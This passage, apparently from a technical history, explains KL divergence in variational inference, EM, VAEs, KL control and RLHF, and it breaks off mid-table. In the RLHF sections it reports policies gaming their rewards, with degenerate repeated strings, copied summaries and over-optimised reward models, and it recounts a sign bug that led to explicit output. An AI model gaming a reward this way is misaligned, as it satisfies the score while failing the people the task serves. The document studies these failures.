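Suppose that z has two states with prior (0.5, 0.5) and that the likelihoods of the data are 0.8 and 0.2. The joint probabilities are 0.4 and 0.1, so p(x) = 0.5, ln p(x) = −0.693 and the posterior is (0.8, 0.2). For q = (0.6, 0.4), the ELBO is 0.6 ln(0.4/0.6) + 0.4 ln(0.1/0.4) = −0.798, and the gap of 0.105 is the KL divergence from q to the posterior. Other choices of q give:

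| q | Average log-likelihood | KL(q‖prior) | ELBO | KL(q‖posterior) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | −0.916 | 0 | −0.916 | 0.223 |
| (0.6, 0.4) | −0.778 | 0.020 | −0.798 | 0.105 |
| (0.8, 0.2) | −0.500 | 0.193 | −0.693 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | −0.223 | 0.693 | −0.916 | 0.223 |

The q in the last row has the highest average log-likelihood, but its KL divergence from the prior is so large that it does no better than leaving q at the prior.

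Forward KL is harder to minimise because it averages over the posterior. *In-Context Parametric Inference* (2025) notes that it cannot be optimised exactly without samples from the posterior. Reverse KL needs samples only from q, which we chose to be simple. Jordan and colleagues also justify reverse KL on the grounds that the q that minimises it gives the tightest lower bound on the evidence.

The gap is usually unknown, so comparing models by their ELBOs can rank them wrongly. Suppose one model has ln p(x) = −100 and a gap of 5 nats, while another has ln p(x) = −102 and a gap of 1 nat. The second has the higher ELBO (−103 against −105), although the first makes the data more than seven times as probable. Blei and colleagues say that choosing models by their ELBO sometimes works but is not justified in theory.

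### EM: alternating steps on one bound

Most models also have parameters θ to estimate, such as the positions of the clusters. Maximum likelihood chooses the θ that maximises ln p(x), which again requires the long sum. In 1977 Dempster, Laird and Rubin published the expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm, a general method for this problem. It alternates between computing the posterior over the hidden variables and re-estimating the parameters as if that posterior were correct.

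In *A View of the EM Algorithm*, Neal and Hinton (1998) showed that both steps of EM raise the same function, the ELBO, which resembles the negative of the free energy in physics. The E step holds θ fixed and sets q to the posterior, which makes the ELBO equal to the log-likelihood. The M step then holds q fixed and picks the θ with the highest ELBO. The log-likelihood can't fall, because the ELBO doesn't decrease in the M step and can never exceed the log-likelihood.

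In the two-state example, let the prior probability w of the first state be a parameter that starts at 0.5. The E step sets q to (0.8, 0.2), which brings the ELBO to −0.693. With this q, the ELBO as a function of w is 0.8 ln w + 0.2 ln(1 − w), so the M step sets w to 0.8 and raises the ELBO to −0.500. The log-likelihood rises further, to ln(0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) = −0.386, because the old q no longer matches the posterior. The next E step closes this gap between the ELBO and the log-likelihood.

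Because the E and M steps share one objective, neither has to optimise it fully. Neal and Hinton updated the distribution of just one hidden variable in each E step, and found that this converged faster on a mixture-fitting problem. If the posterior is intractable, the E step can instead choose the best q in a simple family, as Jordan and colleagues recommend. This weakens the guarantee, because a gap remains between the ELBO and the log-likelihood after the E step. The M step may then raise the ELBO by narrowing that gap while the likelihood falls.

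### Mean-field updates

The simplest family treats the hidden variables as independent, so q(z) is the product q₁(z₁) q₂(z₂) and so on. Physicists developed this mean-field approximation to model magnets, treating each atom as if it responded to the average state of its neighbours. For the diagnostic network, the approximation replaces a table of 2⁶⁰⁰ probabilities with 600 numbers.

To find the best factor q_j while the others stay fixed, average ln p(z, x) over all the other variables and call the result A(z_j). The part of the ELBO that depends on q_j is the average under q_j of A(z_j) − ln q_j(z_j). Apart from a constant, this is the negative KL divergence between q_j and the distribution proportional to exp(A(z_j)). It is largest when the two are equal, so the update is

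q_j(z_j) ∝ exp(average over the other factors of ln p(z, x))

Coordinate ascent applies this update to each factor in turn until the ELBO stops rising.

Suppose the posterior covers two yes/no variables that agree 90 per cent of the time. Both are "yes" with probability 0.45, both are "no" with probability 0.45, and each of the two mixed cases has probability 0.05. If the current q gives the second variable a 60 per cent chance of "yes", the update gives the first variable log-odds of 0.6 ln 9 − 0.4 ln 9 = 0.439, which is a probability of 0.608. Repeated updates raise both probabilities until they settle at 0.75. If they start below 0.5, they settle at 0.25. The true probability is 0.5 for each variable, and q = (0.5, 0.5) also satisfies the equations, but its reverse KL is 0.511, against 0.498 for the lopsided solutions. The lopsided solutions fit better because q treats the variables as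 independent, so it can only make them agree more than half the time by making the same answer more likely for both.

Different starting points can therefore lead to different answers. Blei and colleagues fitted a clustering model to images ten times, each from a random start, and reached ten different ELBO values. But the method is fast. When clustering 10,000 images by colour into 30 groups, it ran orders of magnitude faster than a modern MCMC program. Jordan and colleagues cite an early comparison by Peterson and Anderson, in which mean-field updates ran 10 to 30 times faster than MCMC with roughly equal accuracy. They also list cases where the mean-field approach fails, including networks whose constraints can't all be satisfied at once.

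### Gradients from samples

The mean-field update requires a closed-form average of ln p(z, x), which many models lack, so researchers had to derive a new algorithm for each of those models. Ranganath, Gerrish and Blei (2014), in *Black Box Variational Inference*, replaced the derivation with sampling. Their method requires only a program that can draw z from q and evaluate ln p(z, x) and ln q(z).

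Let λ be the parameters of q and ∇ the gradient with respect to λ, the direction in which a quantity rises fastest. The ELBO is the sum over z of q(z) f(z), where f(z) = ln p(z, x) − ln q(z). Changing λ affects the sum in two ways. It changes the weights q(z), which contributes Σ ∇q(z) f(z), and since ∇q(z) = q(z) ∇ln q(z), this is an average under q. It also changes the ln q(z) inside f, which contributes −Σ q(z) ∇ln q(z) = −Σ ∇q(z). That is zero, because the probabilities always add up to 1. The result is the score-function gradient, named after the statistician's term for ∇ln q:

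∇ELBO = average under q of ∇ln q(z) × [ln p(z, x) − ln q(z)]

Averaging the right side over a few samples gives an unbiased but often very noisy estimate. In the two-state example with q = (0.6, 0.4), let λ be the probability of the first state. The true gradient is 0.981, so λ should rise. A single sample gives an estimate of −0.68 if it is the first state and 3.47 if it is the second, so the estimate has the wrong sign 60% of the time.

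Subtracting a constant from f can reduce this noise without introducing bias, since the average of ∇ln q is zero. In this example, subtracting −0.994 removes all the noise, making both estimates 0.981. In larger problems no constant removes all the noise, so Ranganath and colleagues estimated a good one from the samples. For each variable's gradient, they also dropped the terms of ln p that do not involve that variable.

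They tested the method on records of 33,000 clinic visits by 976 patients with chronic kidney disease. Dropping the irrelevant terms cut the variance by several orders of magnitude, and the constant cut it further. Without either, the algorithm made no noticeable progress in the time allowed. With both changes, it predicted held-out laboratory results better and sooner than an MCMC method given 20 hours. The comparison favoured methods that need little work from the user, and more elaborate MCMC methods might have done better.

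### The variational autoencoder

In *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, Kingma and Welling (2013) found a less noisy gradient for continuous hidden variables, called the reparameterised gradient. If q is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, we can sample z by drawing ε from a standard normal distribution and setting z = μ + σε. The randomness comes from ε, which does not depend on μ or σ, so we can differentiate through z with respect to both.

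For example, when μ = σ = 1, the gradient of the average of z² with respect to μ is 2. The reparameterised estimate from a single sample is 2z, with variance 4. The score-function estimate is z²(z − 1), with variance 30, so it needs 7.5 times as many samples for the same accuracy. The score-function estimate uses only the function's value at each sample, while the reparameterised estimate also uses its slope. Reparameterisation requires z to be continuous, so it cannot be applied directly to discrete choices such as the next token in a text.

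Kingma and Welling used this gradient to train two neural networks together. For each image x, an encoder outputs the means and standard deviations of a normal distribution q(z|x) over a short list of hidden numbers. A decoder turns a sample of z back into a distribution over images. This variational autoencoder does not need a separate search for every image, because the encoder learns to produce q in a single pass. Both networks are trained to maximise the ELBO in its second form, the average of ln p(x|z) minus KL(q(z|x)‖prior). With a standard normal prior, the KL term follows from the formula for bell curves:

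KL(q‖prior) = ½ Σ (μ_j² + σ_j² − 1 − ln σ_j²), summing over hidden numbers j

A hidden number with μ = 1 and σ = 0.5 adds 0.82 nats to the KL divergence. One with μ = 0 and σ = 1 adds nothing, but it carries no information about the image.

Training a variational autoencoder minimises the sum of a forward and a reverse KL divergence. The identities for the likelihood and the ELBO imply that the average negative ELBO over a discrete dataset equals the entropy of the data, plus the forward KL from the data to the model, plus the average reverse KL from the encoder's output to the true posterior. The decoder affects both divergences, so training can favour a decoder whose posterior is easy to approximate over one that fits the data better.

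On handwritten digits and photographs of a face, Kingma and Welling's method converged considerably faster than wake-sleep, an earlier way to train such a pair of networks, and reached a higher ELBO in every experiment. One sample of z per image was enough when each step averaged over 100 images. Adding more hidden numbers than necessary did not cause overfitting, which Kingma and Welling attribute to the KL term. The same term can also lead to posterior collapse, where z carries no information. This can happen when the decoder can model the data well without z, because the encoder can then make the KL term zero by outputting the prior for every image.

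### One curve, two peaks

When the family contains the posterior, both directions of KL reach zero at the same q. The direction matters when the family is too small. Take as the target the two-peaked mixture from the discussion of maximum likelihood, with equal bell curves of variance 1 at −3 and 3, and fit a single bell curve to it in each direction. Write N(m, v) for the curve with mean m and variance v:

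| Fitted curve | Forward KL, nats | Reverse KL, nats |
|---|---|---|
| N(0, 10) | 0.46 | 0.94 |
| N(0, 7.5) | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| N(3, 1) | 8.3 | 0.69 |

Minimising forward KL gives N(0, 10), as maximum likelihood did. *Generalized Guarantees for Variational Inference* (2025) cites the result that the normal distribution with the smallest forward KL always matches the target's mean and variance. Reverse KL is lower for N(3, 1) and its mirror image N(−3, 1) than for N(0, 10). Each in effect leaves out half of the target, but its reverse KL is only ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats.

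Statisticians call a peak of a distribution a mode, and describe reverse KL as mode-seeking and forward KL as mass-covering (or mode-covering). The forward KL fit, N(0, 10), is highest where the target has almost no probability, and the reverse KL fit, N(3, 1), gives almost no probability to half of the values the target produces.

A mode-seeking method may settle on a peak that is neither the highest nor the heaviest. Suppose that the right-hand peak has a tenth of the probability. The reverse KL is then about 2.30 nats for a curve on that peak and 0.11 for one on the other, but both are local minima. An algorithm that starts near the small peak will stay there, because a small move away takes it into a region where the target has low density. *Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (2025) illustrates such minima on a similar mixture. The equal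 mixture also has a third local minimum, at about N(0, 7.5), so an algorithm that starts in the middle can stay there.

Ignoring a peak of the posterior is sometimes harmless. In a clustering model, swapping the labels of two clusters produces a second peak that describes the same clusters, and Blei and colleagues note that one peak is enough for exploring the data or making predictions. But if the two peaks represent different diagnoses, reporting only one is a serious error.

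Symmetry can guarantee that some statistics of the approximation are correct even when the family is too small to contain the target. Marks, Paccagnan and van der Wilk (2026) prove in *Symmetry Guarantees Statistic Recovery in Variational Inference* that if the target has a symmetry that the family respects, and the best approximation is unique, then the approximation has that symmetry too. So if the target is symmetric about a point, a unique best approximation from a symmetric bell-shaped family has exactly the right mean. The two-peak target is symmetric about zero, but N(3, 1) and N(−3, 1) tie for the smallest reverse KL, so the theorem does not apply, and either choice gets the mean wrong by 3.

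### Understated uncertainty

Mean-field approximations usually understate uncertainty even when the posterior has a single peak. For example, suppose the posterior is a normal distribution over two variables, each with variance 1, and with correlation 0.9. The independent q with the smallest reverse KL has the right means but gives each variable a variance of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, which is the variance one variable would have if the other were known. A wider q would have a larger reverse KL because it would often draw pairs far from the long axis of the posterior's elliptical contours, where the posterior density is very low. As a result, q's central 95 per cent interval for each variable has only 61 per cent probability under the posterior.

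Margossian and Saul (2023), in *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off*, prove that for any normal posterior with correlated variables, the independent normal fit never overstates a variance and understates at least one. Adding variables can worsen the understatement while lowering the reverse KL divergence per variable. When every pair of variables has correlation 0.9, going from two variables to 64 reduces the fitted variances from 19 per cent to about 10 per cent of the true ones, and the reverse KL per variable from 0.42 to 0.04 nats. A low KL divergence per variable therefore does not guarantee that the reported uncertainties are right.

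Real posteriors are seldom exactly normal, so Margossian and Saul also compared independent normal fits with long MCMC runs. The test cases included a disease map of Finland and a genetic study of prostate cancer. In every model the fits understated the variances on average, though they sometimes overstated the variance of an individual variable. On a mixture of well-separated peaks, the fit covered only one peak, and in that situation it can understate the variance by any amount.

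Whether an overly narrow posterior matters depends on how it is used. Blei and colleagues cite several studies in which variational methods predicted new data as well as could be expected despite their narrow posteriors. But a doctor or an engineer who needs to know how far off an estimate might be relies on the posterior's width.

### Changing the direction, the divergence or the family

Minimising forward KL gives each variable in the correlated example its correct variance of 1, and some methods use forward KL without samples from the full posterior. Expectation propagation, which Thomas Minka introduced in 2001, treats the posterior as a product of many terms, such as one for each data point, and approximates each term by a simple one. Each step takes the current approximation, replaces one simple term with the exact term it stands for, and fits a simple distribution to the result by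 matching its mean and variance. As *Bayesian Machine Learning Methods For Large Scale Demand Estimation* (2026) explains, each step minimises a forward KL, but only locally. The repeated steps need not minimise the forward KL from the whole posterior, and in the basic algorithm they may fail to converge.

The encoder q(z|x) can also be trained on simulated data. Drawing z from the prior and then x from the likelihood gives pairs from the joint distribution, even when sampling z for a given x is intractable. Fitting q(z|x) to these pairs by maximum likelihood minimises the forward KL, KL(p(z|x) ‖ q(z|x)), averaged over the simulated x. Wake-sleep trains its encoder this way. Kingma and Welling object that its two training objectives do not combine into a bound on the likelihood. Another weakness is that the encoder learns from the model's samples, which may differ from the real data, especially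 early in training.

*Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification* (Margossian, Pillaud-Vivien and Saul, 2024) proves that if the posterior's variables are correlated, an independent q can match at most one of three measures of uncertainty: the variance of each variable, its precision (for a normal posterior, one divided by its variance when the others are known), and the generalised variance, which measures the overall volume of the distribution. In the example, reverse KL matches the precisions but gives a generalised variance of 0.036 instead of 0.19. Forward KL matches the variances but gives a generalised variance of 1.

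Rényi divergences, a family that connects the two directions of KL, give variances between those of forward and reverse KL. For any normal posterior, one of them matches the generalised variance, but which one depends on the correlations that the user is trying to find out. Score-based divergences compare the slopes of the log densities. Margossian and colleagues show that the reverse version gives smaller variances than reverse KL, sometimes collapsing to zero, and the forward version gives larger ones than forward KL, sometimes without limit. A skewed example in *Weighted Fisher divergence for high-dimensional Gaussian variational inference* (2025) fits this pattern. Of the three divergences compared there, the score-based one located the peak best and understated the variance most, while reverse KL did the opposite.

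*Variational objectives for amortized Bayesian inference in inverse problems* (2026) proposes the Jensen–Shannon divergence for problems such as reconstructing an image from a scan. This divergence compares both the posterior and q with a mixture of the two. Because the mixture contains a fixed share of each, the log ratios are bounded above, and the divergence stays finite even if the posterior and q share no outcomes. The term that averages over the posterior also penalises q for missing a peak, but estimating it requires samples from the posterior, or a substitute for them, which reverse KL does not need.

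Choosing q from a richer family addresses the cause of the problem. If q can be a mixture of two bell curves, it can match the two-peak target exactly, and if q can include correlations, it can match the thin ellipse. *Revisiting Unbiased Implicit Variational Inference* (2025) keeps the reverse KL but builds q by passing random noise through a neural network, and argues that this makes q flexible enough that understated variance is rarely relevant. A flexible q can fit all the peaks at once, but training can still stop at a local minimum.

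Recent work on mixtures addresses that risk in two ways. *Stable Global Weighting of Flow Mixtures using Simplex Exponential Moving Average* (2026) trains several normalising flows, which are neural networks that reshape a simple distribution into a complicated one with a known density. It fits each flow by maximum likelihood, which minimises forward KL, to encourage the flows to cover different peaks. This requires samples from the target. *Sampling via Gaussian Mixture Approximations* (2025) instead adjusts the weights of a fixed set of bell curves under reverse KL and monitors the entropy of the weights. With N curves, an entropy near ln N means that the weights are spread widely, and an entropy far below half of ln N signals a collapse onto a few curves. The check cannot detect a peak that none of the curves reach, because reverse KL averages only over values that q produces.

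## From control theory to RLHF: KL as a penalty for leaving a reference model, 2005–2022

In maximum likelihood and variational inference, KL divergence measures the error of an approximation, so the ideal value is zero. In RLHF it is a penalty weighed against a reward, and the best policy usually has a KL divergence above zero. This use comes from control theory, the mathematics of steering a system, such as a robot arm, towards a goal.

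### Paying to change a system's behaviour

Kappen's *A linear theory for control of non-linear stochastic systems* (2005) deals with systems subject to random noise. The controller adds an input u, which incurs a penalty of ½Ru² per unit of time. Kappen assumed that R is inversely proportional to the noise variance ν, so the same input is penalized more where there is less noise.

This cost is proportional to a KL divergence, though Kappen did not describe it that way. Over a short time h, the noise alone produces a normally distributed movement with variance hν, and the push shifts its mean by hu. The KL divergence between the distributions of movement with and without the push is therefore hu²/(2ν). Kappen's cost is this quantity multiplied by the constant λ = Rν.

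In one of his examples, a particle drifts towards a wall with two narrow slits. Without noise, the controller should aim for one slit immediately. With enough noise and enough time left, it should steer towards the middle and choose later, because the noise alone will probably carry the particle close to one of the slits.

In 2006, Emanuel Todorov's *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* defined the cost of control as a KL divergence. A system left alone moves to each possible next state with probability p. The controller can replace p with any distribution u that gives zero probability to moves that are impossible under p, at a cost of KL(u‖p). Todorov interprets ln(u/p) as a price for each next state, which the controller pays if it is positive and collects if it is negative. KL(u‖p) is the expected payment.

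Todorov (2009), in *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, gives the example of a fair coin that costs 1 if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. The controller can bias the coin:

| Probability of heads | Expected cost of heads | KL cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.38 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The best choice is 0.27. Removing heads altogether costs more than it saves, so the best behaviour remains random.

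Control theorists adopted the KL cost largely because it makes problems easier to solve. With it, the best action has an explicit formula, and the equation for future costs becomes linear. On a map of 190,914 internet routers, Todorov's method found the shortest path lengths to a chosen destination about five times as fast as the standard method.

Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, wrote the cost for whole trajectories as KL(controlled‖uncontrolled) plus the expected cost of the states visited, and showed that Kappen's earlier problem is a special case. This is the RLHF objective if the trajectories are texts, the uncontrolled system is a pretrained language model, and the cost of the states is the negative of the reward.

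### Melodies, molecules and chatbots

Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, used KL control to improve a model that writes melodies. They first trained a small neural network on 30,000 songs to predict the next note, by maximum likelihood. Its melodies wandered, and 63 per cent of the notes belonged to an excessively repeated stretch. They then froze one copy as the reference, π_ref, and trained another, the policy π, by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that its outputs earn a higher numerical reward. The reward r came from rules of music theory, such as staying in key and repeating motifs. In the notation used here, they maximised

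average under π of r(y) − β KL(π‖π_ref)

where y is a melody. With β = 0.5, all three versions of their method nearly eliminated excessive repetition and raised the share of notes in a motif from 6 per cent to about 70 per cent or more. Listeners preferred the results of all three to the original model's melodies.

For comparison, Jaques and colleagues trained a policy on the music-theory reward alone. The reference model gave the policy's notes an average log-probability of −3.65, equivalent to a probability of 0.026. That is about 1/38, the probability of each note under a uniform distribution over the 38 possible actions. The policy had lost most of what the original network had learned from real songs.

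The penalty can be split into two parts:

−KL(π‖π_ref) = average under π of ln π_ref(y) + entropy of π

The first part favours sequences plausible under the reference model, and the second, the entropy term, favours variety. The simplest version of *Sequence Tutor* used only the first part. The best policy for that objective always makes the same choice in the same situation, so Jaques and colleagues added some randomness when they generated the melodies. Listeners rated these melodies about as highly as those from the best version with both parts, so the entropy term made no clear difference in that test.

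They also trained a model to write molecules as strings of letters, with a reward for chemically valid, drug-like molecules. The model could exploit the reward by repeating "N" or producing long chains of carbon, so they added penalties for such strings. With β = 2.85, the share of valid molecules rose from 30 to 36 per cent, but one drug-likeness score fell from 0.68 to 0.42 because the model favoured simple molecules with many carbon atoms. The reference model gives carbon a high probability, so the KL penalty did little to discourage this.

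In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) applied the same penalty to chatbots. They trained the chatbots on 14,232 recorded exchanges between people and more than 40 earlier chatbots. The reward combined signs that the person was enjoying the conversation, such as laughter and positive sentiment, with a bonus for asking questions. A chatbot trained without the penalty asked a question in every turn and always used the maximum of 30 tokens, with phrases such as "where did you say to me?". Chatbots trained with the penalty wrote ordinary sentences but became more cheerful and polite. Users rated their fluency between 3.2 and 3.7 out of 7, compared with 2.4 for the chatbot without the penalty.

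The penalty kept the chatbots from collapsing into bad text, but users did not rate their quality above that of the untuned reference model. The chatbots only drew more of the reactions that the reward measured. Jaques and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which did not cover everything that makes a conversation good.

They also used the KL penalty because their chatbots learned from a fixed record and could not try out new replies during training. Reward estimates were unreliable for replies unlike those in the record, and a policy that picks the reply with the highest estimate tends to pick one whose value is overestimated. The penalty kept the policy close to the reference model, and therefore among replies for which there were data. *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (2020) tested the approach with ratings from 80 users and found significant improvements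 over existing methods for learning from fixed data.

### The three stages of RLHF

Hand-written rewards like these are easy to exploit, and they are hard to write for a task such as summarising well. RLHF instead learns the reward from people. Its standard form has three stages.

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example responses. The resulting model is the starting point for the policy, and a frozen copy of it serves as the reference model.

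Next, people compare responses to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model to their choices. Its output is a score r(x, y) for a prompt x and a response y. The probability that a person prefers response A to response B is modelled as

σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d))

Equal scores give each response a 50 per cent probability of being preferred, and a lead of 2 points gives the higher-scoring one 88 per cent. The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the person's choice, so this stage is also maximum likelihood. If 70 per cent of people prefer A, the average loss is lowest when A's score leads by ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. The predictions depend only on differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change them.

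Finally, reinforcement learning trains the policy to maximise

average of r(x, y) − β KL(π‖π_ref)

over prompts x and responses y sampled from the policy. The coefficient β sets the price of each nat of KL divergence in units of reward. Doubling both β and every reward leaves the best policy the same, so the values of β in two projects are comparable only if their rewards are on the same scale.

### A charge for every token

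By the chain rule, the log ratio for a response is the sum of the log ratios for its tokens. Developers can therefore collect the penalty one token at a time. Each token y_t that the policy generates incurs a charge of

β (ln π(y_t | earlier tokens) − ln π_ref(y_t | earlier tokens))

With β = 0.1, the charges for a three-token response might be:

| Token | Probability under π | Probability under π_ref | Log ratio | Charge |
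|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.609 | 0.161 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.693 | −0.069 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

The total penalty is 0.092. If the reward model gives the response a score of 1.5, the policy's net reward is 1.408. The second token's penalty was slightly negative because the policy was less likely than the reference model to write it. Negative token penalties can make the total for a whole response negative, but the average total over responses from the policy is β KL(π‖π_ref), which is never negative. The reward model usually scores only the finished response, while the token penalties show where in the response the policy departed from the reference model.

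The penalty is a reverse KL, KL(π‖π_ref), because it averages the log ratio over responses sampled from the policy. Reinforcement learning already samples these responses to score them. A forward KL penalty would average over responses from the reference model, which would require a second set of samples, and it would hardly respond to strange responses that only the policy writes.

For a model that writes nonsense a tenth of the time, as in the earlier example, the forward KL would be only about 0.105 nats. If the nonsense is a fixed string of 24 tokens, and the reference model gives each token a probability of one in a million, the reverse KL is about 33 nats.

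Reverse KL penalizes a policy relatively little for narrowing its range. Keeping only the top-rated 1 per cent of the reference model's responses gives a reverse KL of 4.6 nats.

### Trust regions limit each update

Reinforcement learning also uses KL divergence in another way, which is easy to confuse with this penalty. Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which John Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2015, limits the KL divergence between the policies before and after an update. It does this because each update relies on samples from the earlier policy, which are a poor guide to policies that behave very differently. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the 2017 successor used in early RLHF, usually replaces the KL limit with a simpler rule that removes the incentive to change a sampled token's probability by more than a set proportion, often 20 per cent, in any one round of updates.

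These limits do not stop a policy from drifting far over many updates, because each update is measured from the latest policy. For Gaussians with equal variance, 100 steps of 0.01 nats each in the same direction produce a divergence of 100² × 0.01 = 100 nats from the starting point.

The RLHF penalty always compares the policy with the same frozen reference. It changes which policy is best, while a trust region only makes the search for the best policy more stable. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques and colleagues contrasted their fixed, pretrained reference with earlier methods that kept the policy close to its previous version. RLHF with PPO penalizes distance from the fixed reference and also limits how far each update moves the policy.

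### GPT-2 with human feedback

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, combined the KL penalty with a learned reward on a 774-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2. They tested four tasks: continuing a book passage with positive sentiment, continuing one with vivid physical description, summarising news articles, and summarising Reddit posts. For each prompt, people picked the best of four responses. Policies trained using 5,000 such choices for each style produced continuations that people preferred to the original model's 88 per cent of the time for positive sentiment and 86 per cent for description.

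The same β could lead to quite different KL divergences in different training runs, which made the runs hard to compare. For the style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues therefore chose a target KL and adjusted β automatically:

error = (current KL − target KL)/target KL, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = β × (1 + 0.1 × error)

If the target is 6 nats and the current KL is 6.3, the error is 0.05 and β rises by 0.5 per cent. At 9 nats the error is capped at 0.2 and β rises by 2 per cent. After 35 consecutive steps at the cap, β would have doubled. The targets were 6 nats for description and 10 for sentiment. Over a 24-token continuation, 10 nats is about 0.42 nats per token, and a typical continuation was about 22,000 times as probable under the policy as under the reference model. The summarization experiments used fixed values of β, 0.1 for news and 0.03 for Reddit.

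To test training without the penalty, Ziegler and colleagues used a simpler reward, the score from a program trained to recognise positive product reviews. The unpenalised policy answered different prompts with the same string, which began "These These These sound flowed instantly". The program rated this as 99.97 per cent likely to be positive. Adding a bonus for entropy produced more varied gibberish with the same score. The part of the penalty that favours text plausible under the reference model was therefore needed for readable output. For the style tasks, they treated the penalty as part of the task definition. They asked people to judge only the style and relied on the penalty to keep the continuations coherent and on topic.

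The penalty did not protect the policy from flaws in the human judgements. After training on 60,000 comparisons, the policy wrote summaries of Reddit posts that people preferred to human-written ones 96 per cent of the time, but it mostly copied whole sentences from the posts. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labellers used copying as a quick check for accuracy. Copied sentences are fluent and usually true, so neither the penalty nor the reward discouraged them.

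A programming error showed even more clearly that a model can write fluently and still behave badly. A change to the code reversed the sign of the reward, which on its own would usually have produced incoherent text. But Ziegler and colleagues report that the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so training optimised the model for negative sentiment while keeping it close to natural language. Reversing both terms in the formula above would instead reward the policy for leaving the reference model, so the signs must have combined differently in the code, though the paper does not explain how. The researchers had told raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep and noticed the problem only when training had finished.

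At a moderate KL divergence of 10 nats from the reference model, a policy can produce only one kind of text, and that can be any kind the reference model would write about once in 22,000 attempts.

### Summaries and InstructGPT

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) applied the full three-stage process to Reddit posts, using models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. They collected comparisons in large batches and worked closely with the people making them, to avoid the mismatch in standards that had affected the earlier summaries. People preferred the smaller model's summaries to the human-written ones 61 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for a model ten times its size trained only on examples.

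Stiennon and colleagues penalized KL divergence from the SFT model, with β = 0.05, and gave two reasons for doing so. The penalty's entropy term encourages exploration and discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of response. The penalty also discourages responses too unlike those the reward model was trained on, where its scores might be wrong.

The penalty does little to protect diversity at this value of β. Restricting the policy to the best 1 per cent of the reference model's responses incurs a penalty of 4.6 × 0.05 = 0.23 units of reward. A lead of 0.23 in the reward model's score corresponds to a preference of only 56 per cent. The policy can therefore gain by discarding the other 99 per cent of responses even when people would barely notice the improvement. The penalty deters gibberish much more strongly, since always writing the 24-token nonsense string from the earlier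 example would incur a penalty of more than 16 units.

There was already some evidence that the penalty does not keep a policy entirely within the range where its reward model is reliable. Ziegler and colleagues compared two ways of collecting human judgements of summaries, both with the penalty in place. In one, people compared only text from the original model, and in the other they also judged new text from the policy as it changed. People preferred the summaries from the second method about 65 per cent of the time, although results varied considerably between training runs. If the penalty had kept the policy close enough to the original model, the new judgements should have mattered less. Later studies tested this more directly by measuring true quality as the KL divergence grew.

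In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used the same three stages to train InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. They applied a per-token penalty for diverging from the SFT model, with β = 0.02. They said this was to reduce over-optimisation of the reward model, in which the score keeps rising while the responses get worse.

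InstructGPT also got worse at some standard tests, such as answering questions about a passage. Raising β as high as 2.0, a hundred times the usual value, did not fully reverse this and lowered the reward considerably. Adding pretraining updates during reinforcement learning worked better. These updates minimise a forward KL from the pretraining text, so they train the policy on text it might no longer generate. The KL penalty applies only to the policy's responses to the reinforcement learning prompts, so the policy can stay close to the reference model there while getting worse at other tasks.

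## The best policy under the penalty, Bayesian inference and DPO, 2022–2025

For any reward and any β, a short formula gives the exact policy that maximises the penalised objective of RLHF. Control theorists had used versions of this formula since the 2000s. In 2022 and 2023 it led to an interpretation of RLHF as Bayesian inference, and to direct preference optimisation (DPO), a training method with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning.

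### The tilted distribution

Fix a prompt and write J(π) for the quantity that RLHF maximises:

J(π) = average under π of r(y) − β KL(π‖π_ref)

Now multiply the reference probability of each response by exp(r(y)/β), and divide by the total so that the results add up to 1:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β), summing over responses y

This is the tilted distribution. To see that it is the best policy, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

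r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z

Written as a single average, J(π) is the average under π of r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)). Substituting the expression for r(y) makes π_ref cancel:

r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) = β ln Z − β ln(π(y)/π*(y))

The average of the last logarithm under π is a KL divergence, and therefore

J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*)

The first term does not depend on the policy. The divergence in the second term is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the unique best policy. Its penalised reward is β ln Z. Maximising the penalised reward is therefore the same as minimising the reverse KL to π*.

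The divergence in the penalty, KL(π‖π_ref), measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model, while KL(π‖π*) measures how far it still is from the best policy. If training starts from the reference model and reaches the optimum, the first rises from zero and the second falls to zero.

Suppose that a prompt has only three possible answers, A, B and C. The reference model gives them probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, the factors exp(r/β) are 1, 2.718 and 7.389, the products are 0.6, 0.815 and 0.739, and Z is 2.154. Dividing by Z gives π* ≈ (0.28, 0.38, 0.34). Other policies do worse:

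| Policy (A, B, C) | Average reward | KL(π‖π_ref) | J(π) | KL(π‖π*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
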